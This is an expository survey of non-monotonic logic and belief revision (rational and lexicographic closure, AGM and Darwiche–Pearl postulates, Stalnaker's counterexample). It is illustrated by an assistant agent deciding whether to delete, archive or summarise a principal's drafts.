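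Suppose the agent has three defaults: t |~ d, t |~ s, and the principal's instruction about holds, t ∧ h |~ ¬d. Their strict versions are t → d, t → s and (t ∧ h) → ¬d. All three can be true together with t if there is no hold, so t has rank 0. But t ∧ h implies d by the first statement and ¬d by the third, so t ∧ h is exceptional for E₀. Only the third default has an exceptional left side, so E₁ contains only t ∧ h |~ ¬d. Nothing in E₁ conflicts with t ∧ h, so t ∧ h has rank 1 and E₂ is empty.

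The agent can now answer questions by comparing ranks:

| What the agent knows (A) | Possible conclusion (B) | Rank of A | Rank of A ∧ ¬B | Does B follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | d | 0 | 1 | yes |
| t | ¬h | 0 | 1 | yes |
| t ∧ w | d | 0 | 1 | yes |
| t ∧ h | d | 1 | 1 | no |
| t ∧ h | ¬d | 1 | 2 | yes |
| t ∧ h | s | 1 | 1 | no |

The first five rows are as they should be. The agent expects deletion and no hold, Tuesday makes no difference, and a hold reverses the conclusion about the drafts. The last row is a mistake. The agent no longer expects the principal to want a summary, although nobody told it anything about summaries. It now has no view on whether she wants one.

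This method always satisfies rational monotony. If A |~ ¬B is not in the closure, then A and A ∧ B have the same rank. If A |~ C is in the closure, then A ∧ ¬C has a higher rank than A. A ∧ B ∧ ¬C ranks at least as high as A ∧ ¬C because it is more specific. So A ∧ B has a lower rank than A ∧ B ∧ ¬C, and the agent concludes C from A ∧ B.

Rational closure also restores some of the inferences P leaves out, without the harm they cause as general rules. Suppose an end-of-quarter calendar alert normally means that a request to tidy is coming. The agent can then chain the two defaults and infer from the alert that the principal will want drafts deleted. It can also conclude from ¬d that she has not asked for a folder under hold to be tidied, which was the third line of the argument by Contraposition. The harmful fourth line, t ∧ h |~ d, still does not follow.

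The computation is efficient by the standards of logic. With n defaults there are at most n rounds, each with at most n + 1 checks of whether some statements can be true together, so the number of checks grows roughly with the square of n. Each check can be slow in the worst case, but it is fast if the strict versions of the defaults are *Horn* formulas. These can be written as if-then rules with only a conjunction of simple statements on the left and at most one simple statement on the right (a rule with nothing on the right means that the conjunction is false). The tidying defaults are all of this kind.

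*Defeasible Conditionals using Answer Set Programming* (Dennison, Heyninck and Meyer, 2026) presents a program that assigns the ranks automatically and then answers questions about what follows. It is written in answer set programming, where the programmer describes what a solution looks like and a solver searches for one. The paper proves the encoding correct, and in its tests the program ran faster than InfOCF, an existing solver. The program accepts only questions with one simple statement, or its negation, on each side of |~. A user would therefore have to replace t ∧ h with a single new statement, such as "this is a request to tidy a folder under hold", and add the strict rule that any such request is a request to tidy.

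### The drowning problem

Dennison and colleagues describe the last step in a way that shows why s disappears. The algorithm discards defaults one whole rank at a time, starting with the lowest, until the rest are consistent with what the agent knows. It then draws ordinary logical conclusions from what is left. The defaults t |~ d and t |~ s both have rank 0, so the algorithm discards both, even though only the first conflicts with the hold. This is the drowning problem, the same defect that blocked the conclusion that penguins have wings. *Nonmonotonic Inferences with Qualitative Conditionals based on Preferred Structures on Worlds* (2020) shows that System Z, Judea Pearl's version of the same construction, has it too.

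Lehmann and Magidor knew about this result and defended it. In their example, most Swedes are blond and tall, and we are about to meet Jon, a short Swede. Rational closure does not settle whether we should expect him to be blond, and they think this is right for a system whose lists contain only positive defaults. If most short Swedes turn out to be blond, we can add that to the list. But if the method had inferred it automatically and only half of short Swedes were blond, no true default would remove the inference, since "short Swedes are normally not blond" would also be false.

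This is a good argument for caution about Swedes, but it is less convincing for an agent with a task. The principal could add t ∧ h |~ s, and rational closure would then keep the summary, but she would have to do the same for every other default that a hold leaves untouched, and again for every other kind of exception. With 20 defaults and 10 kinds of exception, that could mean nearly 200 more entries, not counting cases where two exceptions occur together. Lehmann and Magidor expected that useful lists would be very large.

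Drowning may also remove a conclusion that matters more than the one about a summary. Suppose the agent has a fourth default, that someone who asks for tidying wants her files to stay inside the organisation. This default also has rank 0, so the agent loses that conclusion too when it finds a hold. Finding the hold should have made the agent more careful, but it now has no view on whether she would mind if it emailed the drafts to an outside contractor.

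### Counting the defaults that fail

Lehmann later traced the disagreement to two ways of reading a default. On one reading, "birds fly" is about typical birds, so it no longer applies once a bird turns out to be atypical. On the other, we presume that a bird flies unless there is evidence that it doesn't. He considers rational closure correct for the first reading. The tidying agent seems to need the second, since a hold is not evidence that she doesn't want a summary.

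For the second reading he proposed the *lexicographic closure*. *The lexicographic closure as a revision process* credits the idea to two independent papers, his own from 1995 and one by Salem Benferhat and colleagues from 1993. The lexicographic closure uses the same ranks as rational closure but compares states more finely, by counting how many defaults each state breaks at each rank. A state breaks A |~ B if A is true in it and B is false. Of two states, the one that breaks fewer defaults at the highest rank is more normal. If they are tied, the next rank down decides, and so on, as letters do in dictionary order. A |~ B holds if B is true in all the most normal states in which A is true.

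For the three tidying defaults, with t true throughout, the states line up as follows, from most to least normal:

| States | Rank 1 defaults broken | Rank 0 defaults broken |
|---|---|---|
| (¬h, d, s) | 0 | 0 |
| (¬h, ¬d, s), (¬h, d, ¬s), (h, ¬d, s) | 0 | 1 |
| (¬h, ¬d, ¬s), (h, ¬d, ¬s) | 0 | 2 |
| (h, d, s) | 1 | 0 |
| (h, d, ¬s) | 1 | 1 |

Once the agent learns h, the most normal state left is (h, ¬d, s), so the agent concludes that the principal wants a summary and doesn't want the drafts deleted. Rational closure orders states only by the highest rank at which they break a default, so it merges the second and third rows into one level. On that level (h, ¬d, s) and (h, ¬d, ¬s) are tied, and the agent can no longer conclude s. The finer order keeps s because (h, ¬d, ¬s) breaks one more default than (h, ¬d, s).

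The result is still a rational relation, and it contains everything in the rational closure except in odd cases where a default's left side has no rank. Two of its features are open to dispute. First, it counts breaking one default of rank 1 as worse than breaking any number of rank 0, whereas Lehmann notes that a rival method based on maximum entropy sometimes treats breaking one default of rank 1 as equal to breaking two of rank 0. Second, its conclusions depend on how the defaults are written, which is more awkward in practice.

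Suppose the agent stores the principal's habits as one default, t |~ (d ∧ s), instead of two. A hold violates that default whether or not she wants a summary, so the two states tie again and the agent can no longer infer s (the drowning problem). Adding t |~ s as a separate default restores the inference, even though t |~ s already followed from the existing defaults.

Redundant entries can also do harm. The defaults t |~ d and t |~ s together imply that the principal normally wants both or neither. If the agent records this as a third default and the principal then says that she wants to keep the drafts, the agent can no longer tell whether to expect a summary. Giving her one would break "both or neither", and withholding it would break t |~ s. Without the redundant entry, the agent would still expect s. Lehmann thinks that any method based on the presumptive reading will have this drawback.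 Rational closure doesn't, because adding defaults that already follow never changes its result. An agent that uses lexicographic closure should therefore store each habit separately and leave its own conclusions off the list.

It also takes more computation. Finding the ranks is as easy as before, but the agent must then work out which combination of defaults it can keep, and 30 defaults of equal rank have over a billion subsets. Lehmann suspected that the problem was inherently exponential and called rational closure a "quick and dirty approximation". According to *Towards Non-Monotonic Entailment in Propositional Defeasible Standpoint Logic* (2026), the problem is P^NP-complete. This means that a program with instant answers to hard yes-or-no search problems could solve it in a reasonable number of steps, and that no other problem solvable this way is harder. The difficulty is unlikely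 to matter for a few dozen defaults about folders, but it might for thousands. An agent with that many could try rational closure first and compute the finer order only when a conclusion it cares about has drowned.

Neither method makes it safe to treat the defaults as orders. From t |~ d and t ∧ h |~ ¬d, the agent concludes t |~ ¬h, which is a sensible expectation about folders. If |~ expressed what ought to be the case given a request to tidy, the same step would yield a duty to ensure that there is no hold. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) calls this the "fallacy of the prohibited exception" and finds it in lexicographic closure and other systems. James Delgrande's 2020 account avoids the fallacy, but only because it loses the general obligation along with the unwanted one, which is the drowning problem again.

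## How should an agent revise beliefs that turn out false?

A message may contradict what an agent already believes. AGM revision is the standard account of what the agent should believe next. For a single message, it agrees with the rules for |~, including rational monotony. But for two messages in a row, it constrains the agent so little that the agent can obey every postulate and still resume deleting drafts after the principal has told it not to.

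### The eight AGM postulates

Let K be the set of everything the agent believes. K + A, the *expansion* of K by A, is what the agent gets by adding A, keeping all its old beliefs and drawing every logical consequence. If A contradicts K, then K + A contains every statement there is. K * A is the *revision* of K by A, which has to include A and stay consistent. Cn(X) stands for everything that follows logically from X, ∈ means "belongs to", ⊆ means "is contained in", and A ≡ B means that A and B are logically equivalent. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, and Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, both give essentially this list:

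| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * A = Cn(K * A) | The agent believes whatever follows from its new beliefs. |
| Success | A ∈ K * A | It accepts the new information. |
| Inclusion | K * A ⊆ K + A | It believes nothing beyond what its old beliefs and A together imply. |
| Vacuity | If ¬A ∉ K, then K + A ⊆ K * A | If A doesn't contradict its beliefs, it keeps them all. |
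| Consistency | If A is consistent, so is K * A | It contradicts itself only if A does. |
| Extensionality | If A ≡ B, then K * A = K * B | The wording of a message makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | K * (A ∧ B) ⊆ (K * A) + B | Revising by A and B together yields nothing beyond revising by A and then adding B. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬B ∉ K * A, then (K * A) + B ⊆ K * (A ∧ B) | If B doesn't contradict the beliefs revised by A, revising by A and B together keeps all of those beliefs. |

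Suppose the agent has read the request to tidy and believes d, s and ¬h. If it learns that today is Tuesday, Vacuity requires it to keep all three beliefs. If it learns h, Vacuity doesn't apply, because h contradicts ¬h, and Inclusion rules nothing out, because K + h contains every statement. The agent has to give up ¬h, but the postulates don't determine whether it must also give up d or s.

Jin and Thielscher (2006), in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, point out that the list assumes that new information is more reliable than old beliefs and that it describes a world that hasn't changed. Either assumption can fail, since messages can be wrong and principals can change their minds.

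### Translating revision into |~

David Makinson and Peter Gärdenfors showed in 1991 that this theory and non-monotonic logic are largely the same subject. Lin uses their result to compare the two in *Belief Revision Theory*. Let K be the agent's beliefs before the request arrived, and let A |~ B hold exactly when B ∈ K * A. Then t |~ d means the agent would believe d after revising by t.

Under this translation, Success becomes Reflexivity, and Extensionality becomes Left Logical Equivalence. Closure gives Right Weakening and And. Superexpansion becomes the rule for reasoning under a supposition. If t ∧ h |~ s, then s is in K * (t ∧ h), so by Superexpansion s follows from K * t together with h. Hence h → s is in K * t, which means t |~ (h → s). In System P, this rule follows from Or, and Or follows from this rule together with the other rules.

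Subexpansion matches rational monotony:

1. Suppose A |~ C holds and A |~ ¬B does not. Then C ∈ K * A and ¬B ∉ K * A.
2. Expansion removes nothing, so C ∈ (K * A) + B.
3. By Subexpansion, C ∈ K * (A ∧ B), which means A ∧ B |~ C.

For the other direction, assume rational monotony, suppose ¬B ∉ K * A, and let C be any statement in (K * A) + B. Then B → C is in K * A, so by rational monotony it is also in K * (A ∧ B). That set also contains B, by Success and Closure, so it contains C.

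As Camargo notes, Inclusion and Vacuity are the cases of Superexpansion and Subexpansion in which A is a logical truth, so they add nothing new. Learning a logical truth doesn't change the agent's beliefs, so K * A is K. Vacuity is therefore rational monotony applied to the agent's current beliefs.

Consistency is the only postulate without a counterpart among the rules for |~, because those rules allow a relation to treat a logically possible statement as impossible. Lin describes a weaker theory that keeps Closure, Success, Extensionality and Consistency and adds only Cautious Monotony and Or. This theory is system P with Consistency, and AGM adds only rational monotony to it. Anyone who rejects rational monotony must therefore reject AGM too.

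Belief revision and non-monotonic inference also have matching models. Adam Grove proved in 1988 that a revision method satisfies AGM exactly when some smooth ranking of worlds by plausibility generates it, just as a ranked model generates |~. The weaker theory allows worlds that are not comparable, as preferential models do.

### How much may an agent forget?

AGM requires a plausibility order but doesn't supply one. Isaac Levi described revision by A as first removing ¬A from the agent's beliefs and then adding A. The agent can usually do the first step in more than one way. If it believes both t → d and (t ∧ h) → ¬d, and then learns t ∧ h, it must give up one of the two conditionals, and logic alone doesn't determine which. Alchourrón and colleagues had the agent consider the largest subsets of K that don't imply ¬A, select the best of them, and keep what those have in common. They proved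 that if the selection follows a transitive ranking, the result satisfies the postulates, and that every method satisfying the postulates arises in this way.

The ranking can be very bad. Jin and Thielscher discuss *amnesic revision*, in which the agent keeps all its beliefs if the new information is compatible with them and otherwise forgets everything except the new information. An amnesic agent that learned of the hold would lose the summary, and also its principal's name and the location of the folder. Yet amnesic revision satisfies all eight postulates. It ranks worlds on only two levels, those that fit the old beliefs and all the others. The philosopher Hans Rott concluded from such cases that it is a "pure myth" that AGM rests on minimal change.

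Vacuity can also make an agent keep too much. Lin imagines someone who once dropped a belief for no good reason, took up its opposite, and remembers doing so. She now learns something compatible with what she believes. Vacuity requires her to keep the mistaken belief, although the sensible thing is to restore the old one. An agent that finds a reasoning error in its own log is in the same position. Lin answers that the postulates describe an agent that has never made a mistake, and that researchers still have to explain what they imply for agents that have. This is a substantial gap if the theory is to guide software that makes mistakes.

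### Two messages in a row

Suppose the agent thinks the request to tidy could mean that the principal wants the drafts deleted, archived or left alone. It ranks these readings 0, 1 and 2, with lower numbers for more plausible readings, so it believes she wants the drafts deleted. She then writes that she doesn't want them deleted, and a minute later that she doesn't want them archived either. Her wish has been the same throughout, and the two messages together leave only the reading that she wants the drafts left alone.

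After "not delete", AGM requires the agent to believe that she wants the drafts archived, because archiving is the most plausible reading left. "Not archive" then contradicts this belief, so the agent needs a new ranking to revise it. Booth and Meyer (2011), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, explain that AGM fixes only the top of the new ranking. Deletion and leaving the drafts alone can therefore come in either order.

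*Natural revision*, usually credited to Craig Boutilier, moves the most plausible reading that fits the message to the top and leaves the others in their old order. *Lexicographic revision*, due to Abhaya Nayak, moves every reading that fits the message above every reading that doesn't, and otherwise preserves the old order. The rankings develop as follows, from most to least plausible:

| Method | At first | After "not delete" | After "not archive" |
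|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | delete, archive, leave alone | archive, delete, leave alone | delete, archive, leave alone |
| Lexicographic | delete, archive, leave alone | archive, leave alone, delete | leave alone, delete, archive |

With natural revision, "not delete" moves archiving to the top of the plausibility ranking but keeps deletion above leaving the drafts alone. When "not archive" arrives, deletion is the most plausible remaining reading, so the agent plans to delete the drafts. With lexicographic revision, "not delete" moves both archiving and leaving the drafts alone above deletion. When "not archive" arrives, leaving the drafts alone is the most plausible remaining reading, so the agent correctly does that.

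Natural revision has restored the original ranking, so each time the principal sent the same two messages again, the agent would switch to archiving and then back to deletion.

The rationale for natural revision is that it changes as few of the agent's conditional beliefs as AGM permits. Before any message arrived, the agent believed that if she didn't want the drafts archived, she would want them deleted. Natural revision preserves this conditional belief, which is a poor choice because "not delete" is evidence against it.

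### The Darwiche–Pearl postulates

Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates in 1997. They apply to an agent's *belief state*, which includes its plausibility ranking as well as its beliefs. Two agents may both believe that the drafts should go to the archive but differ on which alternative is next most plausible, so a list of beliefs doesn't determine the next revision. Let E be a belief state, Bel(E) the beliefs in it, and E * A * B the state after the agent learns A and then B.

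- *DP1*: if B implies A, then Bel(E * A * B) = Bel(E * B). "Not delete" makes no difference if the more specific "leave them alone" follows it.
- *DP2*: if B implies ¬A, then Bel(E * A * B) = Bel(E * B). "Not delete" makes no difference if the principal then says "delete them after all".
- *DP3*: if A ∈ Bel(E * B), then A ∈ Bel(E * A * B). If the agent would believe A on learning B alone, it also believes A after learning A and then B.
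- *DP4*: if ¬A ∉ Bel(E * B), then ¬A ∉ Bel(E * A * B). If B alone wouldn't lead the agent to reject A, learning A beforehand can't lead it to do so.

Each postulate corresponds to a condition on rankings. DP1 holds if learning A preserves the order among worlds where A is true, and DP2 holds if it preserves the order among worlds where A is false. DP3 and DP4 concern the order between a world where A is true and a world where A is false. DP3 requires the first world to remain more plausible than the second if it was before, and DP4 requires it to remain at least as plausible if it was at least as plausible before.

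Both methods meet these conditions. Natural revision moves up only the most plausible worlds where A is true. These already came before the other worlds where A is true, so the order among the worlds where A is true doesn't change. The worlds where A is false also keep their order, and none of them overtakes a world where A is true. Lexicographic revision moves all the worlds where A is true ahead of all the worlds where A is false and keeps the order within each group.

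So the four postulates allow the return to deletion. DP3 and DP4 preserve the ranking of a reading that fits the message only when it already ranks at least as high as one that doesn't, and deletion started out ranked above both alternatives.

The postulates still exclude some bad methods. Jin and Thielscher prove that amnesic revision violates DP2 but obeys the other three. Suppose the agent knows only that the principal wants the drafts deleted or archived. She says "delete" and then rules out deletion. DP2 requires the agent to conclude that she wants them archived, as it would if she had never said "delete". An amnesic agent doesn't reach this conclusion because it has forgotten that archiving was the alternative.

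DP2 is also the most disputed of the four. Suppose the principal asks in one message for the drafts to be archived and for a summary in French, then says she doesn't want the drafts archived. Her second message contradicts her first taken as a whole, so DP2 makes the agent forget the request for a French summary too. Konieczny and Pérez raised this objection with an example about a faulty circuit. Jin and Thielscher reply that DP2 treats each message as a single item, and that the agent should take in independent requests one at a time. That is sensible, but somebody then has to divide messages into independent parts before the logic can be applied.

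### Should the latest message always win?

Dividing the message doesn't help an agent that uses natural revision. Suppose it expects deletion, has no view on the language of the summary, and learns that the principal wants French. Natural revision moves only the reading "delete, in French" to the top. If she then says "not delete", the remaining readings are ranked as they were before she mentioned French, so the agent again has no view on the language. Darwiche and Pearl objected to natural revision with an example of this form, about a red animal that appears to be a bird. When an expert says it isn't a bird, natural revision makes the observer stop believing it is red.

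Booth and Meyer, and independently Jin and Thielscher, proposed the same remedy, which Jin and Thielscher call *Independence*: if ¬A ∉ Bel(E * B), then A ∈ Bel(E * A * B). "Not delete" alone would not have led the agent to reject French, so the agent must keep French. Independence rules out natural revision as a general method.

However, Independence doesn't stop the agent from returning to the belief that the principal wants the drafts deleted. The rule doesn't apply here, because "not archive" alone would have left the agent with that belief, which is the negation of "not delete". Booth and Meyer's method, *restrained revision*, satisfies Independence but otherwise changes the ranking as little as possible. Here it gives the same result as natural revision.

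*Recalcitrance*, which Nayak and colleagues proposed in 1996, does exclude this outcome. It requires that A ∈ Bel(E * A * B) whenever B does not logically imply ¬A. "Not archive" doesn't imply "delete", because the agent could also leave the drafts alone, so it must go on believing "not delete". Only lexicographic revision satisfies Recalcitrance together with AGM, DP1 and DP2.

Jin and Thielscher consider Recalcitrance too strict. In a case they discuss, which has the same form as the tidying request, an agent believes that Tweety is a singing bird, then learns that Tweety isn't a bird, and then learns that it doesn't sing. They argue that if the agent was firmly convinced from the start that anything that doesn't sing is a bird, it may reasonably go back to thinking that Tweety is one. This defence is weak for the tidying request, because the agent is only guessing that she wants deletion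 if she doesn't want archiving, and she has since said that she doesn't want deletion.

In other cases the objection is stronger. Booth and Meyer describe visitors to a wildlife park who see clearly that a creature is red. A local tells them that, since it is red, it must be a bird, but when it comes closer it is obviously not a bird. Lexicographic revision makes the visitors keep the local's rule and conclude that the creature isn't red. An agent could make the same mistake if it read on a folder's label that the folder belonged to a certain project, heard from a colleague that all of that project's drafts were disposable, and then found that the drafts in the folder were not. With lexicographic revision, it would still believe the colleague and conclude that the folder belonged to another project.

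Booth and Meyer therefore propose a rule that favours the older beliefs. Two claims A and B *counteract* if learning either one alone would lead the agent to reject the other. When they do, an agent following the rule rejects A after learning A and then B. This preserves the beliefs that the creature is red and that the folder belongs with its project, but it also makes the tidying agent return to deletion. Darwiche and Pearl had already rejected the rule because of an example about a murder. Detectives believe that exactly one of John and Mary is guilty, then get persuasive evidence against John, followed by persuasive evidence against Mary. Under the rule, they would conclude that John is innocent, but Darwiche and Pearl think they should suspect both.

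These cases have nearly the same logical form, so a rule based on logical form probably can't get all of them right. They differ in how much authority each piece of information has. A principal's word about her own wishes should normally outweigh the agent's guess, and a colleague's passing remark shouldn't outweigh a label the agent has read itself.

### Using the strength of evidence

Jin and Thielscher's method, *reinforcement revision*, can take this into account. The agent gives each message a strength m, a positive whole number. It lowers the ranks of all readings that fit the message by the same amount, so that the lowest becomes 0. It then adds m to the rank of every other reading.

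In the tidying request, after "not delete", archiving has rank 0, leaving alone has rank 1 and deletion has rank m. If m is 1, leaving alone and deletion are tied, so after "not archive" the agent believes only that she wants one of the two, and this is a good time to ask. If m is 2 or more, the agent leaves the drafts alone. In the label example, suppose the agent assigns rank 3 to the possibility that the folder belongs to another project and strength 1 to the colleague's remark. When the remark turns out to be wrong, the agent drops it and keeps its belief about the project.

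The strengths of repeated reports add up, so hearing "not delete" twice with strength 1 has the same effect as hearing it once with strength 2. Jin and Thielscher recommend this for information from several independent sources. It is less appropriate when the agent reads the same message twice.

The size of the gaps between ranks also matters here. If leaving the drafts alone had started at rank 3, the agent would leave them alone only if m were at least 3, even though the order of the readings is unchanged. Natural, lexicographic and restrained revision ignore such gaps. *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (2018) observes that, under most proposals for strengthening the Darwiche–Pearl postulates, what an agent would believe after each possible single message fully determines what it will believe after any two.

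An agent that uses only the order also has trouble becoming undecided. Once it ranks one reading above another, natural and lexicographic revision can reverse the two but never make them tie. *Iterated belief revision* (2025) compares methods by what they enable an agent to do, including whether it can come to believe two conditions equally, and treats this separately from which postulates they satisfy. The ability to reach a tie seems useful for an agent that should ask when it can't tell what its principal wants.

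The agent still needs a way to set the strengths. Camargo's function avoids this by adding enough to every world that contradicts the message to place it behind every world that fits. He argues that this captures the intuition behind AGM better than several other numerical functions do. But it is in effect lexicographic revision, so an agent that used it would believe the colleague's remark over the label.

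### From theory to working agents

In *From Doyle to AGM*, Almeida and Casals (2026) survey the field with implementation in mind and find a wide gap between theory and practice. Exact AGM revision is generally co-NP-complete, so a counterexample to a wrong "yes" is quick to check, but no known method finds the right answer quickly in every case. Approximations are faster but may lose the guarantees that make AGM attractive. A set of beliefs that contains all its logical consequences is also infinite, so no program can store it in full.

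Researchers have addressed the storage problem with *belief bases*, finite lists of the statements an agent holds explicitly. Jon Doyle took a similar approach in the late 1970s with *truth maintenance systems*, programs that record the reasons for each belief so that when a reason no longer holds, they can find the beliefs that depended on it. Almeida and Casals think that the theory of belief bases is now mature enough for use in real agents, and that these early programs contain neglected lessons about how to build such agents. They leave detailed designs to later work.

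Some working programs exist. Jin and Thielscher implemented a version of reinforcement revision for belief bases in 2004, and Camargo provides code for his function. Agents that must also track what other people believe are harder to build. The tidying agent may need to do this, because the principal might not know about the hold. Thielscher and Son extend the AGM and Darwiche–Pearl postulates to several agents, using a program that stores all the agents' beliefs, including those about one another, in a single model. Their simple method, a relative of amnesic revision, satisfies all the extended AGM postulates and all but one of the extended Darwiche–Pearl postulates.

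Revising beliefs takes negligible computation when an agent has only three readings of a request, but finding the right ranking is harder. Almeida and Casals note that AGM requires preferences among beliefs but gives little guidance on how to get them from users, data or experts. The ranks 0, 1 and 2 in the tidying example were assumed, and with a different ranking, natural revision could have reached the right answer from the same two messages.

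## When does rational monotony give the wrong answer?

Every ranking in the tidying example either places one of any two readings of the request above the other or ties them. Rational monotony depends on this, because in the ranked models that define it, any two states can be compared. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker described a case where such a complete ranking looks unjustified, and where a sensible person gives up a conclusion that rational monotony requires her to keep.

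### Three composers

Someone believes that Verdi was Italian and that Bizet and Satie were French. If she learns that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots, she should stop believing that Verdi was Italian and that Bizet was French, because both may have been Italian or both French. She has learned nothing about Satie, so she still believes that he was French. If she also learns that Verdi and Satie were compatriots, all three must have had the same nationality, but she can't tell whether it was French or Italian.

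Strasser and Antonelli (2024), in *Robert Stalnaker’s Counter-Example to Rational Monotony*, express this using |~, where A |~ B means that someone with these initial beliefs would infer B on learning A.

- From "Verdi and Bizet were compatriots", she infers that Satie is French.
- From the same premise, she does not infer that Verdi and Satie were not compatriots, since Verdi may have been French.
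- From both claims about compatriots together, she does not infer that Satie is French.

The first two lines meet the conditions of rational monotony, which then requires the inference that she declines to make in the third.

The composer story began as an example about conditional sentences, which Lin traces from the philosopher W. V. Quine through a 1986 paper by Matthew Ginsberg on counterfactuals. Stalnaker (1994), in *What is a nonmonotonic consequence relation?*, distinguishes two possible readings of |~. On the first, B follows from A if ordinary logic derives B from everything A implicitly conveys. On the second, B follows from A if one should accept B after revising one's beliefs to accommodate A. The composer example fits the second reading, because "Verdi and Bizet were compatriots" conveys nothing about Satie, and the belief that he is French was held before the revision.

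### Three reports

The same thing can happen with goals. An agent is preparing reports V, B and S. It believes its principal wants V in euros, and B and S in dollars. It then learns that V and B must share a currency (p), perhaps because they will appear in one table. Later it learns that V and S must too (q). Should it still expect the principal to want S in dollars?

After p, four combinations are possible:

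| V, B, S | Original beliefs given up | Number given up | Does q hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| dollars, dollars, dollars | V | 1 | yes |
| euros, euros, dollars | B | 1 | no |
| dollars, dollars, euros | V and S | 2 | no |
| euros, euros, euros | B and S | 2 | yes |

Suppose first that the agent counts departures from its original beliefs and considers a combination more plausible the fewer it has.

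1. Given p, the first two rows are the most plausible, with one departure each. Both have S in dollars, so the agent still expects that.
2. The first row also makes q true, so the agent has not concluded that q is false.
3. Given p and q, only the first and last rows remain. "All in dollars" has one departure and "all in euros" has two, so the agent expects dollars throughout.

Rational monotony holds, and S stays in dollars.

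Now suppose the agent considers one combination more plausible than another only if it requires giving up a proper subset of the beliefs the other requires giving up. Given p, the first row is more plausible than the third, because V alone is a proper subset of V and S, and the second is more plausible than the fourth for the same reason. The agent therefore expects S in dollars, as before, and again has not ruled out q. But once it learns q, it must compare giving up V with giving up B and S. Neither set contains the other, so both rows remain and the agent no longer knows which currency she wants for S. The agent's inferences therefore violate rational monotony, but they still satisfy every rule of system P, because a finite set of states with such an order is a preferential model.

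Counting leads the agent to convert V and send everything in dollars without asking. Set inclusion leaves two options open, so the agent has a reason to ask first.

### Must any two hypotheses be comparable?

Any ranking should make "euros, euros, dollars" more plausible than "all in euros", which gives up the same belief about B and one more. Suppose the agent ranks every possibility and can't choose between "euros, euros, dollars" and "all in dollars" after learning p. These two are then tied, so "all in dollars" must also be more plausible than "all in euros", and the agent has to expect dollars when it learns q. It could remain undecided after learning q only if "all in dollars" and "all in euros" were tied. But then "euros, euros, dollars" would be more plausible than "all in dollars", and the agent would have concluded from p alone that V should be in euros, and therefore that q was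 false.

The dispute is about whether two hypotheses are always tied when an agent can't choose between them. Making one hypothesis slightly less plausible breaks a tie, but a slight change to one of two incomparable hypotheses may leave them incomparable. In 2009, Stalnaker remarked that AGM forces a tie wherever neither possibility has priority, and that it might be more reasonable to call such possibilities incomparable.

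A defender of rational monotony can reply that the agent should decide how firmly it holds each belief. Suppose giving up the belief about V carries a penalty of 3, and giving up either of the others carries a penalty of 1. After learning p, the agent concludes that V and B should be in euros and S in dollars, with a total penalty of 1. This conclusion contradicts q, so rational monotony doesn't require the agent to keep S in dollars when it learns q. "All in euros" then has a penalty of 2 and "all in dollars" has a penalty of 3, so the agent switches S to euros. Any other positive penalties also produce a ranking and so obey the rule.

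Often, though, the agent has no basis for choosing how much weight to give each belief. One combination gives up less total weight than another under *every* choice of positive weights exactly when the beliefs it gives up are a proper subset of those the other gives up. Set inclusion is therefore a natural order for an agent that knows what it believes but not how firmly it should hold each belief. The same difficulty arose with Lehmann and Magidor's lists of defaults, where the inferences shared by several rational relations need not obey rational monotony.

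Counting mistakes is reasonable if the three beliefs rest on separate evidence of similar quality, since one mistake is then more likely than two. But suppose the agent believed that B and S should be in dollars because of a single old email. If the email is unreliable, both beliefs lose their support, and giving up both involves only one mistake. "All in euros" is then as plausible as "all in dollars" or "euros, euros, dollars", so the agent should have stopped expecting S in dollars as soon as it learned p. In that case, there is no conclusion for rational monotony to preserve. The example works only if the agent has a reason to expect S in dollars that still holds when it doubts its belief about B.

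### A weaker rule

Set inclusion also has a problem. Suppose that after p the agent learns that V and S must have *different* currencies. Two rows remain, one where the agent gives up B and one where it gives up V and S. Neither set contains the other, so the agent again stops expecting S in dollars. It would thus abandon that conclusion whether it learned that the currencies must be the same or different, which violates Negation Rationality. The result also looks wrong in itself, because the agent originally believed that V and S should have different currencies. Learning p made it suspend that belief, and learning that the belief was right after all is no reason to doubt that S should be in dollars.

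*Disjunctive rationality* excludes such cases by requiring that if A ∨ B |~ C, then A |~ C or B |~ C. Negation rationality is the special case in which the two alternatives are "A and B" and "A and not B". Within system P, rational monotony implies disjunctive rationality. If A ∨ B |~ C holds in a ranked model, then C is true in every state at the lowest level where A ∨ B is true. At least one of these states makes A or B true. If one makes A true, then all the minimal states for A are at that level, so C is true in them and A |~ C. Similarly, if one makes B true, then B |~ C.

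One can keep disjunctive rationality and still agree with Stalnaker. Start with set inclusion and add a single comparison, that "euros, euros, dollars" is more plausible than "dollars, dollars, euros". An agent would have this order if it knew that its evidence about V was at least as good as its evidence about B, but not how much better. Giving up V and S then always costs more than giving up B, but giving up V might cost more or less than giving up B and S. The three orders yield these answers to the question whether S should be in dollars:

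| Order | After p | After p and q | After p and not q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | yes | yes | yes |
| Set inclusion with the extra comparison | yes | undecided | yes |
| Set inclusion | yes | undecided | undecided |

The middle row violates rational monotony but satisfies disjunctive rationality, which is weaker. To violate disjunctive rationality, A ∨ B would have to include two states that are each less plausible than some other state in A ∨ B, with no state there more plausible than both. In the middle order, only "dollars, dollars, euros" and "all in euros" are less plausible than some other state. The only state more plausible than "all in euros" is "euros, euros, dollars", which is also more plausible than "dollars, dollars, euros". This seems the best version of Stalnaker's objection, because the agent drops the conclusion about S only when it learns something that counts against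 that conclusion.

The agent that uses plain set inclusion stops believing that S should be in dollars, but it doesn't start believing that S should be in euros. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) distinguishes giving up a belief from coming to believe its negation. Under its weaker principle, someone who discovers p, and did not believe that p was false, shouldn't go from believing a statement to believing its negation. Both versions of set inclusion obey that principle here.

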